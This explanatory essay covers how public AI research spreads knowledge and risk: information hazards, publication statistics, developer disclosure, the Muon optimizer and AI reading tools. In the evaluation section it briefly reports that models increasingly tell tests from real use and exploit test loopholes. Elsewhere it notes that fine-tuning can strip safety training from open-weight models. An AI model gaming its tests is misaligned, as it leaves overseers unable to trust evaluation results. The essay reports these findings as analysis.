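# Public research on AI systems: how it spreads understanding and dangerous knowledge

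## What is published about AI systems, and what makes some of it dangerous

Public research on artificial intelligence consists of the papers, technical reports, software and finished models that companies, universities and hobbyists publish. It covers how developers build AI systems, how those systems work inside and where they fail. Most of it concerns models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. A training process sets these numbers by exposing the program to large amounts of text and other data. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier AI systems.

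Most of this material does no harm, but some of it could help a person do damage, and the field has argued for years about how to handle that part. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons. OpenAI faced this question in February 2019, when it announced a language model, GPT-2, and kept back the weights of its larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was futile.

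### What developers and researchers release

A training recipe describes how to make a model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its models of that name, contains a detailed one. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters in 61 layers. DeepSeek gives the width of the layers and the peak learning rate, 0.0002, which governs how far each training step moves the weights. It also says that it trained the model on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using up to 94.4 million for each adjustment of the weights. The company is much vaguer about the text itself. It lists categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, and outlines some filtering. A reader with enough computers could copy the design and the schedule but would have to assemble the training text independently. DeepSeek also shares two tricks that kept the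 training run stable, and admits that it doesn't fully understand why they work.

Interpretability papers explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings, for instance by tracing which internal signals precede a mistake in arithmetic. Readers can still learn only a limited amount from them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that even developers often cannot explain why their models behave as they do.

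Evaluation reports record how a model performed on a set of tests. Red-team reports describe deliberate attempts to find inputs that make a model misbehave. Readers can learn from both what a model can do and where it fails, but reassuring scores deserve some suspicion because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. Developers also report their biological and chemical tests in varying detail and withhold some results entirely.

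A system card is a developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections than before. Its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. Outsiders who read a system card like this get the developer's judgement and some of the evidence behind it, but all of it comes from the company that wants to sell the model.

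Code and weights are different because a recipient can run them. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Such releases vary in completeness. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with the code for running them but not for training them. Releases are also permanent because, as Bengio and colleagues stress, a hosting site cannot delete the copies that people have already made.

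"Publishing" covers a range of acts. Shevlane and Dafoe list basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. A low-skilled attacker or defender will get much less from basic insights than from easy-to-use tools. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) adds decisions about audience and publicity, and points out that normal practice already falls short of full openness. For example, researchers don't run a media campaign for every paper.

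### Three kinds of risky knowledge

Dual-use research has results that can be used for both good and harm. Bengio and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic so that it designed more toxic ones.

The broader term is information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as the risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when that information could do harm or help someone else do it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an example. Three of the types he described matter for AI research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the pathogen's sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea of a fission bomb, or proof that one works. An attention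 hazard arises when someone points out a potent possibility that was already public, which shortens an adversary's long search through possible ways of doing harm. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression can have the same effect, because secrecy suggests that the information is valuable.

One kind of risky knowledge in AI research is how to build or modify a capable model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so instructions alone help few people. Modifying an open-weight model costs far less, and a malicious user can train it further on harmful examples or undo its safety training.

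Another kind of research shows where a model's safeguards are weak. The developer needs this knowledge to fix the weakness, but an attacker can use it until the fix arrives. A company that runs a model on its own servers can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas the maker of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update. Weaknesses found in an open model may also reveal similar ones in closed models.

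The remaining kind of dangerous knowledge comes from other fields, such as biology and computer security, and models learn it from published text. Much of what a model can tell a would-be weapon maker was already on the internet, but Bengio and colleagues report that a model lets a novice find it faster and adapt it to the task at hand. Withholding AI papers would not contain this knowledge, because it was published in other fields' journals. The risk depends on which texts the developer trains on and which questions the model will answer. An AI paper can still add an attention hazard by identifying which model gives the best advice.

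### From publication to harm

A published result contributes to harm only if a person with bad intentions finds it, understands it, reproduces it and then applies it. Defenders can follow the same steps with the same result to build protections, and which side gains more varies from case to case.

A barrier at any one step can stop the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people who intend harm come across a method, ten understand it and one has the equipment to make it work. An AI tutor that raises the ten to fifty does not increase misuse if the additional forty have no equipment. More publishing or reading therefore does not necessarily lead to more misuse. But making the hardest step slightly easier could increase misuse more than publishing many more papers would.

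A reader may understand a published method and still be unable to reproduce it, because reproduction can take tacit as well as explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as the learning rate in DeepSeek's report. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and that a written description does not convey, such as a technician's sense that a cell culture is about to fail. The need for tacit knowledge has long been a barrier for novices, but there are signs that models can supply part of it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Carrying out a procedure takes more than diagnosing its failures, however, and some experts argue that getting equipment and regulated materials and executing complex procedures remain serious obstacles.

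Some publications let people use research without fully understanding or reproducing it. Someone who downloads open weights can run the model without understanding how its makers trained it, and a ready-made tool removes most of the work of reproduction. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the people who gain most from a publication to be in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Formats that are easier to use presumably extend that zone to less capable people.

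Uplift and marginal risk both measure how much difference a source of help makes. Uplift is how much the help increases a person's success at a task. If volunteers with a chatbot complete a laboratory exercise more often than volunteers with only a search engine, the gap is the chatbot's uplift. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A new open model that writes fraudulent emails no better than existing free tools adds little marginal risk, even if the emails are harmful.

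*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a procedure for judging open models by their marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps: specify the threat, assess the risk that exists without open models, assess the existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, judge how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties. Applied to two types of misuse, the procedure gave a low marginal risk for one and a considerable one for the other. It does not settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

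A deeper objection is that small risks accumulate. Bengio and colleagues warn that the total can become large even if each release adds only an acceptable amount to the one before. Shevlane and Dafoe raise a related problem with what they call counterfactual possession, the argument that an attacker would have had the knowledge without the publication. They accept the argument where the attacker could have discovered the knowledge alone or learnt it from other attackers. They reject it where a researcher says only that another group will publish soon, since every group can say the same. They argue that the researcher should ask instead what decision would be right for the whole field. That seems correct as a rule for setting norms, though it does not change how little risk a single paper adds when its contents are already widely available.

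### A harmless result on its way through

All of these steps are easier to follow with a result that nobody fears, such as Muon. Muon is an optimizer, the rule for changing a model's weights at each training step. Keller Jordan and six colleagues posted it on Jordan's website on 8 December 2024, according to the reference list of *EnergyCal* (2026). The blogger varunneal writes that it came out of a public contest to train a GPT-style model as fast as possible. He quotes Jordan as seeing no link between how good a paper about an optimizer looks and whether the optimizer works: "I only trust speedruns." A count of journal articles would miss this web post, where one of the more influential training methods of recent years first appeared.

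Understanding the Muon optimizer takes some linear algebra. In ordinary gradient descent, a program computes the gradient ∇f(w), the direction in which the error f grows fastest as the weights w change, and takes a small step the other way: new w = w − λ∇f(w), where λ is the learning rate. *The muon optimizer*, a course page at Bowdoin College, starts from this formula and then explains that the weights between two layers form a matrix, which makes sense to keep intact. Muon accumulates past gradients in a matrix M, which can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, a factorization taught in linear algebra courses. The matrix Σ holds the strength of each direction in the update. Muon drops Σ and uses approximately UVᵀ, so all directions count about equally and a few strong ones cannot dominate.

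Muon does this without computing the factors. It scales M down, then repeatedly replaces it with aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M, where a, b and c are fixed coefficients. DeepSeek's version repeats this step ten times. The first eight use coefficients that bring the strengths close to 1 quickly, and the last two use coefficients that settle them there.

Several others reproduced Muon. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed less data and less training time than AdamW, the standard choice. In *AdamW or Muon?*, the blogger lucaslingle implemented the method by adapting a paper's appendix and ran his own comparison. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot had to add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and carefully adjust the size of each update to make Muon work on large models. Moonshot released a 16-billion-parameter model trained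 this way on 5.7 trillion tokens, along with intermediate checkpoints. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI, now offers Muon with a choice between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's, according to its documentation, so programmers can use the method without understanding it or reproducing the research.

*Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) notes that by September 2025 developers had used Muon on models of up to a trillion parameters, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. DeepSeek-V4 later used it too. On a much smaller scale, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), part of a project to build open language models for Portuguese, reports a trial on about 25 billion tokens. Gradient volatility, a measure of how erratically training proceeds, was 0.077 with Muon and AdamW together and 0.191 with AdamW alone, and the developers adopted the combination for their full run.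 Researchers are still studying the method's exact advantages, as the title of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) suggests.

According to lucaslingle, one group estimated that Muon roughly doubles what a given amount of computing achieves. A malicious developer could get the same benefit as easily as the Portuguese team did, but it is useful only to someone who already has the chips, data and skill to train a model.

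## How much is published, and how much of it explains frontier systems

Researchers publish far more about artificial intelligence than they did ten years ago, but how much more depends on what counts as an AI paper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics, gives one of the broader counts, with roughly 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024. Stanford HAI took English-language computer science publications from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and used a program to sort them by topic from details such as the title and abstract. The AI count includes journal articles, conference papers, preprints, books and dissertations of any quality. AI made up 40.9% of all the computer science publications in the catalogue in 2024.

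Much of the field's most important work appears at conferences, where reviewers select the papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014, so the tenfold increase looks slightly larger than it was. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers three of the same conferences, plus the main ones for language processing and computer vision. It counts 2,445 papers in 2017, 14,399 in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025. Even the larger of the two 2024 counts is less than 6% of Stanford HAI's total for that year.

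Many researchers post their work on arXiv, a public server for preprints. Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, fitted an exponential trend to arXiv's monthly submission counts, adjusting for the season and the number of weekdays. Submissions to cs.AI, the server's category for artificial intelligence, grew about 47% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, enough to more than quadruple, while submissions with no computer science listing grew about 8% a year (Contaldi, 2026). However, a paper can be listed in several categories, and Contaldi counts it in each one, so some of the growth in cs.AI may come from researchers adding that label to papers they would have posted anyway. The machine-learning category, cs.LG, grew only about 18% a year, which is consistent with this explanation.

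The yearly rates make the counts easier to compare. The first two are simple averages calculated from the totals.

| Source | Papers included | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI publications in computer science, in English | 2013–2024 | about 9% |
| Coakley and colleagues | AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS | 2014–2024 | about 26% |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2017–2025 | about 30% |
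| Contaldi | arXiv papers listed in cs.AI | January 2022 – November 2025 | about 47% |

A much larger number appeared in the summer of 2026. According to Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis put the number of AI papers published worldwide in 2025 at 919,486. One year of growth cannot explain the gap, since Stanford HAI's count rose 6.3% from 2023 to 2024 and another year at that rate would bring it to about 274,000. The larger number is probably higher because it includes papers that apply AI in other fields, such as a hospital study that trains a program to read scans. *Application of artificial intelligence in life science* reports 17,998 AI-related life-science papers for 2023 alone, and *More papers, fewer breakthroughs* describes a sharp rise in papers using AI across almost all disciplines. A paper about using AI to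 read heart scans does not explain how to build a frontier model.

### Papers written by machines

Every publication count gives a careful experiment and a machine-written summary the same weight, and AI has made the summaries easy to produce. For Contaldi's own paper, for example, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, retrieved the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours, while he directed it through some 60 interactions. He estimates that a comparable analysis would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

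Survey papers, which summarise a field, seem especially easy to automate. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2020 and 2024 with words such as "survey" or "overview" in the title. The yearly number rose throughout, and growth accelerated around 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its competitors came out. Scores from a program that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written rose too. The researchers also found more than five reviews of a single new technical standard within about a month. Publishing several near-identical surveys raises the paper count but explains little more than one would.

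Lin and colleagues' evidence is only suggestive. They argue for a policy, and programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes, which become harder to correct as models and writing habits change. They also report that any two of ten recent surveys on one topic shared about 60–70% of their references, but careful human authors covering that topic would also share many.

Contaldi used only submission counts and details such as author lists, not detection programs. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, its highest monthly total ever. From December 2025, soon after developers released models that can work for long periods with little supervision, the number of papers outside computer science was about 17% above its earlier trend. Mathematics papers with no computer science listing more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. But submissions to cs.AI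 did not jump in the same way and were slightly below their own steep trend.

Machine-written papers may therefore have inflated the totals most in other fields, but AI papers may have the problem too. cs.AI was still about 43% larger in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and a steady growth rate could hide a rising share of papers written without much care, because submission counts don't distinguish them from careful work.

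Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month, including rejected ones, and to three active papers at once. According to Contaldi, arXiv cited an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. He expects the limit to reduce the volume only modestly, because about two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from more authors and only a small part from authors writing more. The limit applies to the submitting account, so it does not restrict how many papers a person can co-author. By 23 October, arXiv had received 31,672 submissions that month, 14% more than in all of October 2025. There was no visible slowdown, but three weeks is too short a time to judge the policy.

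### Few papers look inside the models

Papers about language models, the technology behind most frontier systems, have grown faster than the field as a whole. At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" up to 2022. There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or about 19% of all papers that year. The total number of papers grew by only about 63% between 2023 and 2025. This growth in language model papers is the best evidence in the publication counts that public knowledge relevant to frontier systems is growing quickly. But the keyword is broad, so a paper that uses a language model to grade essays counts as much as one that explains why the model makes mistakes.

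Counts of interpretability papers are far smaller and depend heavily on the search term. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications. "Explainable artificial intelligence" returned 934 papers for 2022 and 1,963 for 2024, while "mechanistic interpretability" returned three and 23 for the same years.

Explainable AI covers any effort to account for a system's decisions, including methods that rank which entries in a loan application mattered most to a refusal. Some of these methods work without looking inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation by finding what the internal parts of a network do and how they work together.

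The figure of 23 is certainly too low. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that many researchers do this work without using the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", and that much of it appears on blogs and forums that the databases don't cover. Searches can also overcount, because the same phrase in a medical database returns papers about biological mechanisms. Even if the true number for 2024 were ten times as high, it would be less than 0.1% of Stanford HAI's total for that year.

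Most of the models in these studies are also a long way from the frontier. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list milestones from 2020 to 2023, and the models include an image classifier called InceptionV1, the language model GPT-2 and small networks that researchers built for the purpose. Small models are easier to take apart, and access to larger ones can be a serious obstacle. One of the main methods, activation patching, shows why:

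1. The researcher gives the model an input that it handles correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and stores the internal signals, called activations.
2. The researcher changes the input so that the answer changes, for instance by replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.
3. The researcher runs the changed input again but swaps in some of the stored activations. If the answer moves from Rome back towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark's location.

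Doing this means reading and overwriting the model's internal signals, which usually requires the weights. Stanford HAI reports that 45 of 95 notable models from 2025 were available through an API, which lets a user's program send inputs and receive outputs while the developer keeps the weights. Outsiders cannot patch such a model unless the developer gives them special access. They can study a smaller open model and hope that the findings carry over, but it is still a hypothesis that similar mechanisms recur across models.

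### What developers keep back

Companies often don't publish the information that would help most. Stanford HAI uses a list of notable models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects models by hand for advancing the state of the art, being historically important or being widely cited. Industry produced 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI identified in 2025. Developers released no training code for 80 of the 95, and released open-source training code for only four. In 2020, the number of models with no released training code was about the same as the number with open-source training code. Ordinary research, by contrast, has become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental conference papers with both code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

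Developers have also stopped publishing some basic facts about their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that actual counts have probably grown more than this, because the companies with the largest models no longer report theirs.

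*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, using 100 criteria such as whether the developer reveals how much computing the final training run used. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the measurement. Wan and colleagues rewrote the criteria for 2025, adding some about how developers acquire data and how people use the models. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got only 14 points. Companies that prepare their own reports for the index tend to score higher. In 2024 every company submitted one, often with facts it had never published before, but in 2025 six of the 13 did not, and the researchers had to search for the information themselves.

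Comparing each company's scores across years removes the effect of the new entrants, though not of the new criteria. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral, a French developer, 37. The rewritten criteria could easily explain the small losses, but the large ones are harder to dismiss. Some earlier disclosures also stopped. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Such changes are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average, because they involve the same company and the same questions.

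The index covers much more than technical explanation, including water use, whistleblower protection and the largest government contracts. A company could improve on all of these without helping anyone understand its model. But Wan and colleagues found that companies are among their most secretive about training data and training compute, which are both central to explaining how a model was made.

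Releasing the weights doesn't solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 points. Anyone can examine the finished model, but the process that produced it may remain largely unknown. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can choose to disclose far more.

Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis instead examined scholarly papers from 317 private AI companies that had reached a valuation above $1 billion between 1998 and 2025, and found that 166 had never led a paper. A company led a paper if one of its researchers was first or last author, which usually indicates a substantial contribution (Grasso, 2026, *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*). The whole group led 950 of the 919,486 papers from 2025. According to Herald Business, the 16 most productive companies accounted for about 60% of the group's papers, and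 OpenAI, with some 4,500 employees, had only eight researchers with five or more papers. The study had not yet been peer reviewed when these reports appeared.

These numbers are less informative about frontier systems than they seem. A company that sells an AI accounting tool may have no research to publish. The definition also leaves out companies listed on a stock exchange, such as Google and Meta. 许 (2026) notes in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article for the newspaper China Science Daily, that the study did not track blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their models and release code or data.

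Xu also quotes researchers who explain why companies have little reason to publish. A drug company can patent a discovery before describing it in a journal, but an AI company usually gains little from revealing a technical advance. The standard example of the risk in publishing is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of it, yet the rest of the industry uses the idea without paying. Commercial interest probably explains much of the secrecy, although developers also withhold some details to prevent misuse.

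### What still reaches the public

System cards are now one of the main public sources on closed models. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose how they evaluated a model's capabilities and risks, even when they say little about how they built it, so the cards reveal much more about what a model does than why it does it. The tests are hard to repeat because companies often give too little detail about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

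Reports on open-weight models offer more to people who want to build a model. The DeepSeek-V4 report, for example, gives the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, details that the leading American companies do not disclose for several of their largest models. Grasso writes that the Chinese companies in the study by Loisel and colleagues publish more consistently than the American ones. He also writes that Moonshot recently released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. That release would not count as a paper, but it gives interpretability researchers a large model whose internals they can study.

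Some influential explanations first appear as web posts, as the Muon optimizer did. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability to blogs and forums. One widely used tool, the logit lens, came from a 2020 post by someone writing as nostalgebraist. A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally turns only the last layer's result into a prediction. The logit lens applies that final conversion to earlier layers. It multiplies the internal state *h* at layer *l* by the model's output matrix *W*, so that *z* = *Wh* gives a score for every word the model could produce next. Researchers can then compare layers to see how the prediction develops. The method needs one multiplication per layer and no new training, and other researchers quickly adopted it. Companies now announce models in similarly informal posts, but nobody reviews these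 before publication and the company chooses what to include.

Outsiders can also reconstruct some of what companies withhold. Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it, or from the model's design. If neither is known, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is public. These estimates give a rough idea of scale, but they can't reveal the training data or the methods that a developer tried and abandoned.

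Publicly available code and models have also multiplied. Stanford HAI counted about 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in 2025. Most were personal or experimental, and only 206,880 had at least ten stars, which users give to bookmark or like a project. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, yearly model uploads more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Avijit Ghosh, a researcher at Hugging Face, told 许 that the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its claims and build on its work.

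By that standard, public explanation of frontier systems has probably not kept pace with the number of papers, though nobody has measured it directly. Public knowledge of how to build and study open-weight models has clearly grown, and a skilled reader may learn more from a single detailed report by a developer such as DeepSeek than from thousands of ordinary papers. For the leading closed models, the public gets test results and some safety information, but in several cases it now learns less about their size, data and training than it did about earlier models. The growth in AI papers is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone outside the companies developing closed models could learn about building or modifying those systems, for good or harm.

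## Who can understand AI research, and how AI tools change that

Anyone can download the DeepSeek-V4 report, but few people could understand it. How far published research spreads useful or dangerous knowledge depends partly on how many people understand it. AI tools that explain papers may be increasing that number.

Understanding a research result can mean following it, explaining it or judging whether it is true. A person who follows a summary of the Muon optimizer can say that it stops a few strong directions from dominating each update of a model's weights. A person who can explain the result can also say why dropping the matrix Σ has that effect, and what would go wrong if the method took too few steps to approximate UVᵀ. Judging whether the result is true is harder, because it requires knowing to ask, for example, whether the researchers tuned AdamW, the rival method, as carefully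 as they tuned Muon. The largest experiments on AI reading tools tested mainly whether people could follow a text, which is the easiest of these abilities to score.

### What readers needed before AI assistants

Before AI assistants, a reader needed mathematics, vocabulary, background papers and someone to ask in order to understand AI research. A person who hasn't studied linear algebra can't interpret the formula M = UΣVᵀ, and papers about training usually also require calculus and probability. The vocabulary can mislead because many technical terms are ordinary words. "Attention", for instance, is a calculation that sets how much each word in a text influences the processing of another. Researchers often leave such terms undefined because they write for specialists.

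Papers also depend on earlier papers. A comparison of Muon with AdamW makes sense only to a reader who knows AdamW, which is a modification of an older optimizer, Adam. A doctoral student who got stuck could ask a supervisor, while someone outside a university might post a question on a forum and hope for an answer. A good colleague could also pass on things that papers leave out, for example that nobody else had got a method to work.

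Free teaching material lowered these barriers well before chatbots did. The fast.ai course had programmers train neural networks first and taught the mathematics later. Jay Alammar's web article *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018) explained with diagrams how a transformer works. Distill, an online journal that published from 2017 to 2021, specialised in interactive articles, including a series on how parts of the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves and other shapes.

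In interpretability, open software helped as much as teaching. Activation patching, the experiment with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, once required researchers to write their own code for intercepting a model's internal signals. TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda started, lets users store and replace those signals with a few lines of code. ARENA, a free course, includes exercises that use the library. The website Neuronpedia lets people browse the internal features of several open models without writing code.

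All of this takes time to learn from, though, and it covers only popular topics, so most AI papers have no illustrated guide. Software that helps with any paper is a newer idea. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) cites a 2021 system by Head and colleagues that shows definitions of terms and symbols where they appear in a paper. A language model can also explain a whole passage on request.

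### How an AI reading tool works

Suppose a programmer asks such a tool whether Muon saves computing power on large models. Products differ, but a typical one starts by searching for relevant papers. An ordinary keyword search finds only documents that contain the words typed, so it is little use to a newcomer who doesn't know the word "optimizer". Many AI tools instead convert the question and each paper into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool can then rank the papers by a score:

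similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for the paper. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This lowers the vocabulary barrier, but the score measures only how close the topics are, so a careless paper about Muon can outrank a careful one. The tool also searches only its own database, which may not include the web post where Muon first appeared.

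Next, the tool splits the papers into passages, ranks them in the same way and gives the best ones to a language model along with the question. This saves the reader from hunting through the text, which *TreeReader* (2025) found, through interviews with researchers, to be a main difficulty in reading papers. But a passage can lose its context. If a paper reports a saving on page 3 and says on page 9 that it applies only to small models, the tool may retrieve only the passage on page 3.

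The model then writes a summary, which reduces background reading. Five of the researchers in the *TreeReader* interviews used AI summaries, but mainly for papers outside their own field, because the summaries were too wordy on subjects they knew. A summary can also omit a condition or add something that the paper doesn't contain. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short AI summaries varied widely in length and could be less readable than the abstracts they replaced.

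Simplification replaces technical language with common words and adds definitions. It helps most with vocabulary, but some technical words have no exact common equivalent. For example, a tool that changed "orthogonal directions" to "independent directions" in an explanation of Muon would make the sentence easier to read but wrong, because independent directions need not be at right angles.

AI translation lets people read papers in languages they don't know. An English speaker could use it to read a Chinese developer's technical report, and a student in Brazil who doesn't read English could use it to read most of the AI literature. But if the tool confuses two technical terms, the reader can't easily tell.

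An AI tool that answers follow-up questions is the closest substitute for a colleague. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) describes software in which a reader selects a passage, clicks a "Comment" button and types a question. The answer appears in the margin, with an icon marking it as AI-written. The reader can ask as many basic questions as he likes without embarrassment, but he has to know what to ask. If the tool answers only from the paper, he also can't learn from it that other groups failed to repeat the result.

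### Use of the tools and their skill at searching

Researchers use language models a great deal, but there is little data on how much they use them for reading. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 81% of 816 academic authors had used one somewhere in their work, including for writing and editing. The wider public's use is also unclear. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers know little about how chatbots change what people do on the rest of the web.

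AI literature reviews did poorly in two evaluations. In one of them, *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, two raters compared AI answers to background questions with the answers in published reviews of medical evidence. The average match was 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI answers were easier to read and gave more general background, but the published ones were more relevant and nuanced. Only one of the models could supply scientific citations.

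In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists assessed an AI-written review of cross-education, the effect by which training one limb strengthens the other. They found that it repeated well-known ideas without connecting them to the number, type or quality of the studies. Both evaluations concern health research. Assistants that search before they answer should at least cite better. Their failure to show how strong the evidence is may be harder to fix, and newcomers to a field need to know which findings have strong support.

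### Whether simpler texts help people follow research

Google ran the largest experiment on simplification. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) tested 4,563 people on 31 short texts. The texts covered biomedical papers, biology, law, finance, literature, philosophy, aerospace and computer science. The researchers excluded anyone who reported a background in the texts' subject. Each text had two multiple-choice questions with five options each, so guessing would score about 20%.

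The simplifier was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast Google model. To find good instructions for it, the researchers had other Gemini models score its rewrites for readability and for errors. An invented fact counted as four error points and a lost detail as one, and a rewrite's error was its total points divided by ten. The score for each set of instructions was its average readability minus its average error. Another model kept revising the instructions to raise this score, and the researchers stopped it after 824 rounds, when the improvement levelled off.

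Participants were randomly assigned to read the original text, the simplified version, or both. Only some could look back at the text while answering questions. In that group, people who read the original answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and people who read the simplified version answered 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Hiding the text lowered scores by up to about 9 points, but the gain from simplification stayed at about 4 points.

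The gain was 14.6 points on biomedical papers, 5.5 on finance, 3.8 on aerospace and computer science and 3.5 on law. Simplification tended to help most on questions that few people could answer from the original text, which were common for the biomedical papers. Accuracy rose by 38 points on one question about a lung disease, where the original passage mentioned "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" and the simplified version explained that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs.

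The computer science result is weak evidence about AI papers, because the four texts in that group were news items about aerospace, computing and robotics. It is also imprecise. Guidroz and colleagues call the smaller gains significant, but the biomedical estimate, from a similar number of people, had a margin of about six points either way. A margin that wide around the 3.8-point gain for computer science would include zero.

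The study as a whole has other limits. It used short excerpts because long texts in a pilot had turned the exercise into a search for the right sentence. Its multiple-choice questions tested whether people could follow a passage but not whether they could explain it. The participants were survey-takers with no particular interest in the subjects, so a motivated reader might gain more or less than they did. Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old, and current models may simplify text better.

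Participants who read simplified texts also felt more confident and found the task easier, even in several subjects where their scores rose little. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between feeling and performance with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. In that study, 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical research. For three other abstracts, they asked a chatbot at least three questions and then read a summary tailored to those questions. They averaged 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension questions with the chatbot and 9.03 with the expert summaries. They also rated the tailored summaries higher, but a person's ratings did not predict how much they had understood.

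The improvement may have other causes. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped, and the two kinds of summary differed in length and style. The results include only the 50 people who finished all the reading tests, out of 83 who began them, and those 50 may have been the most motivated. Thirteen of the 50 did worse with the chatbot. Most of the thirteen lost a single point, but some of those who lost more had conversations that drifted into speculation or away from the main findings.

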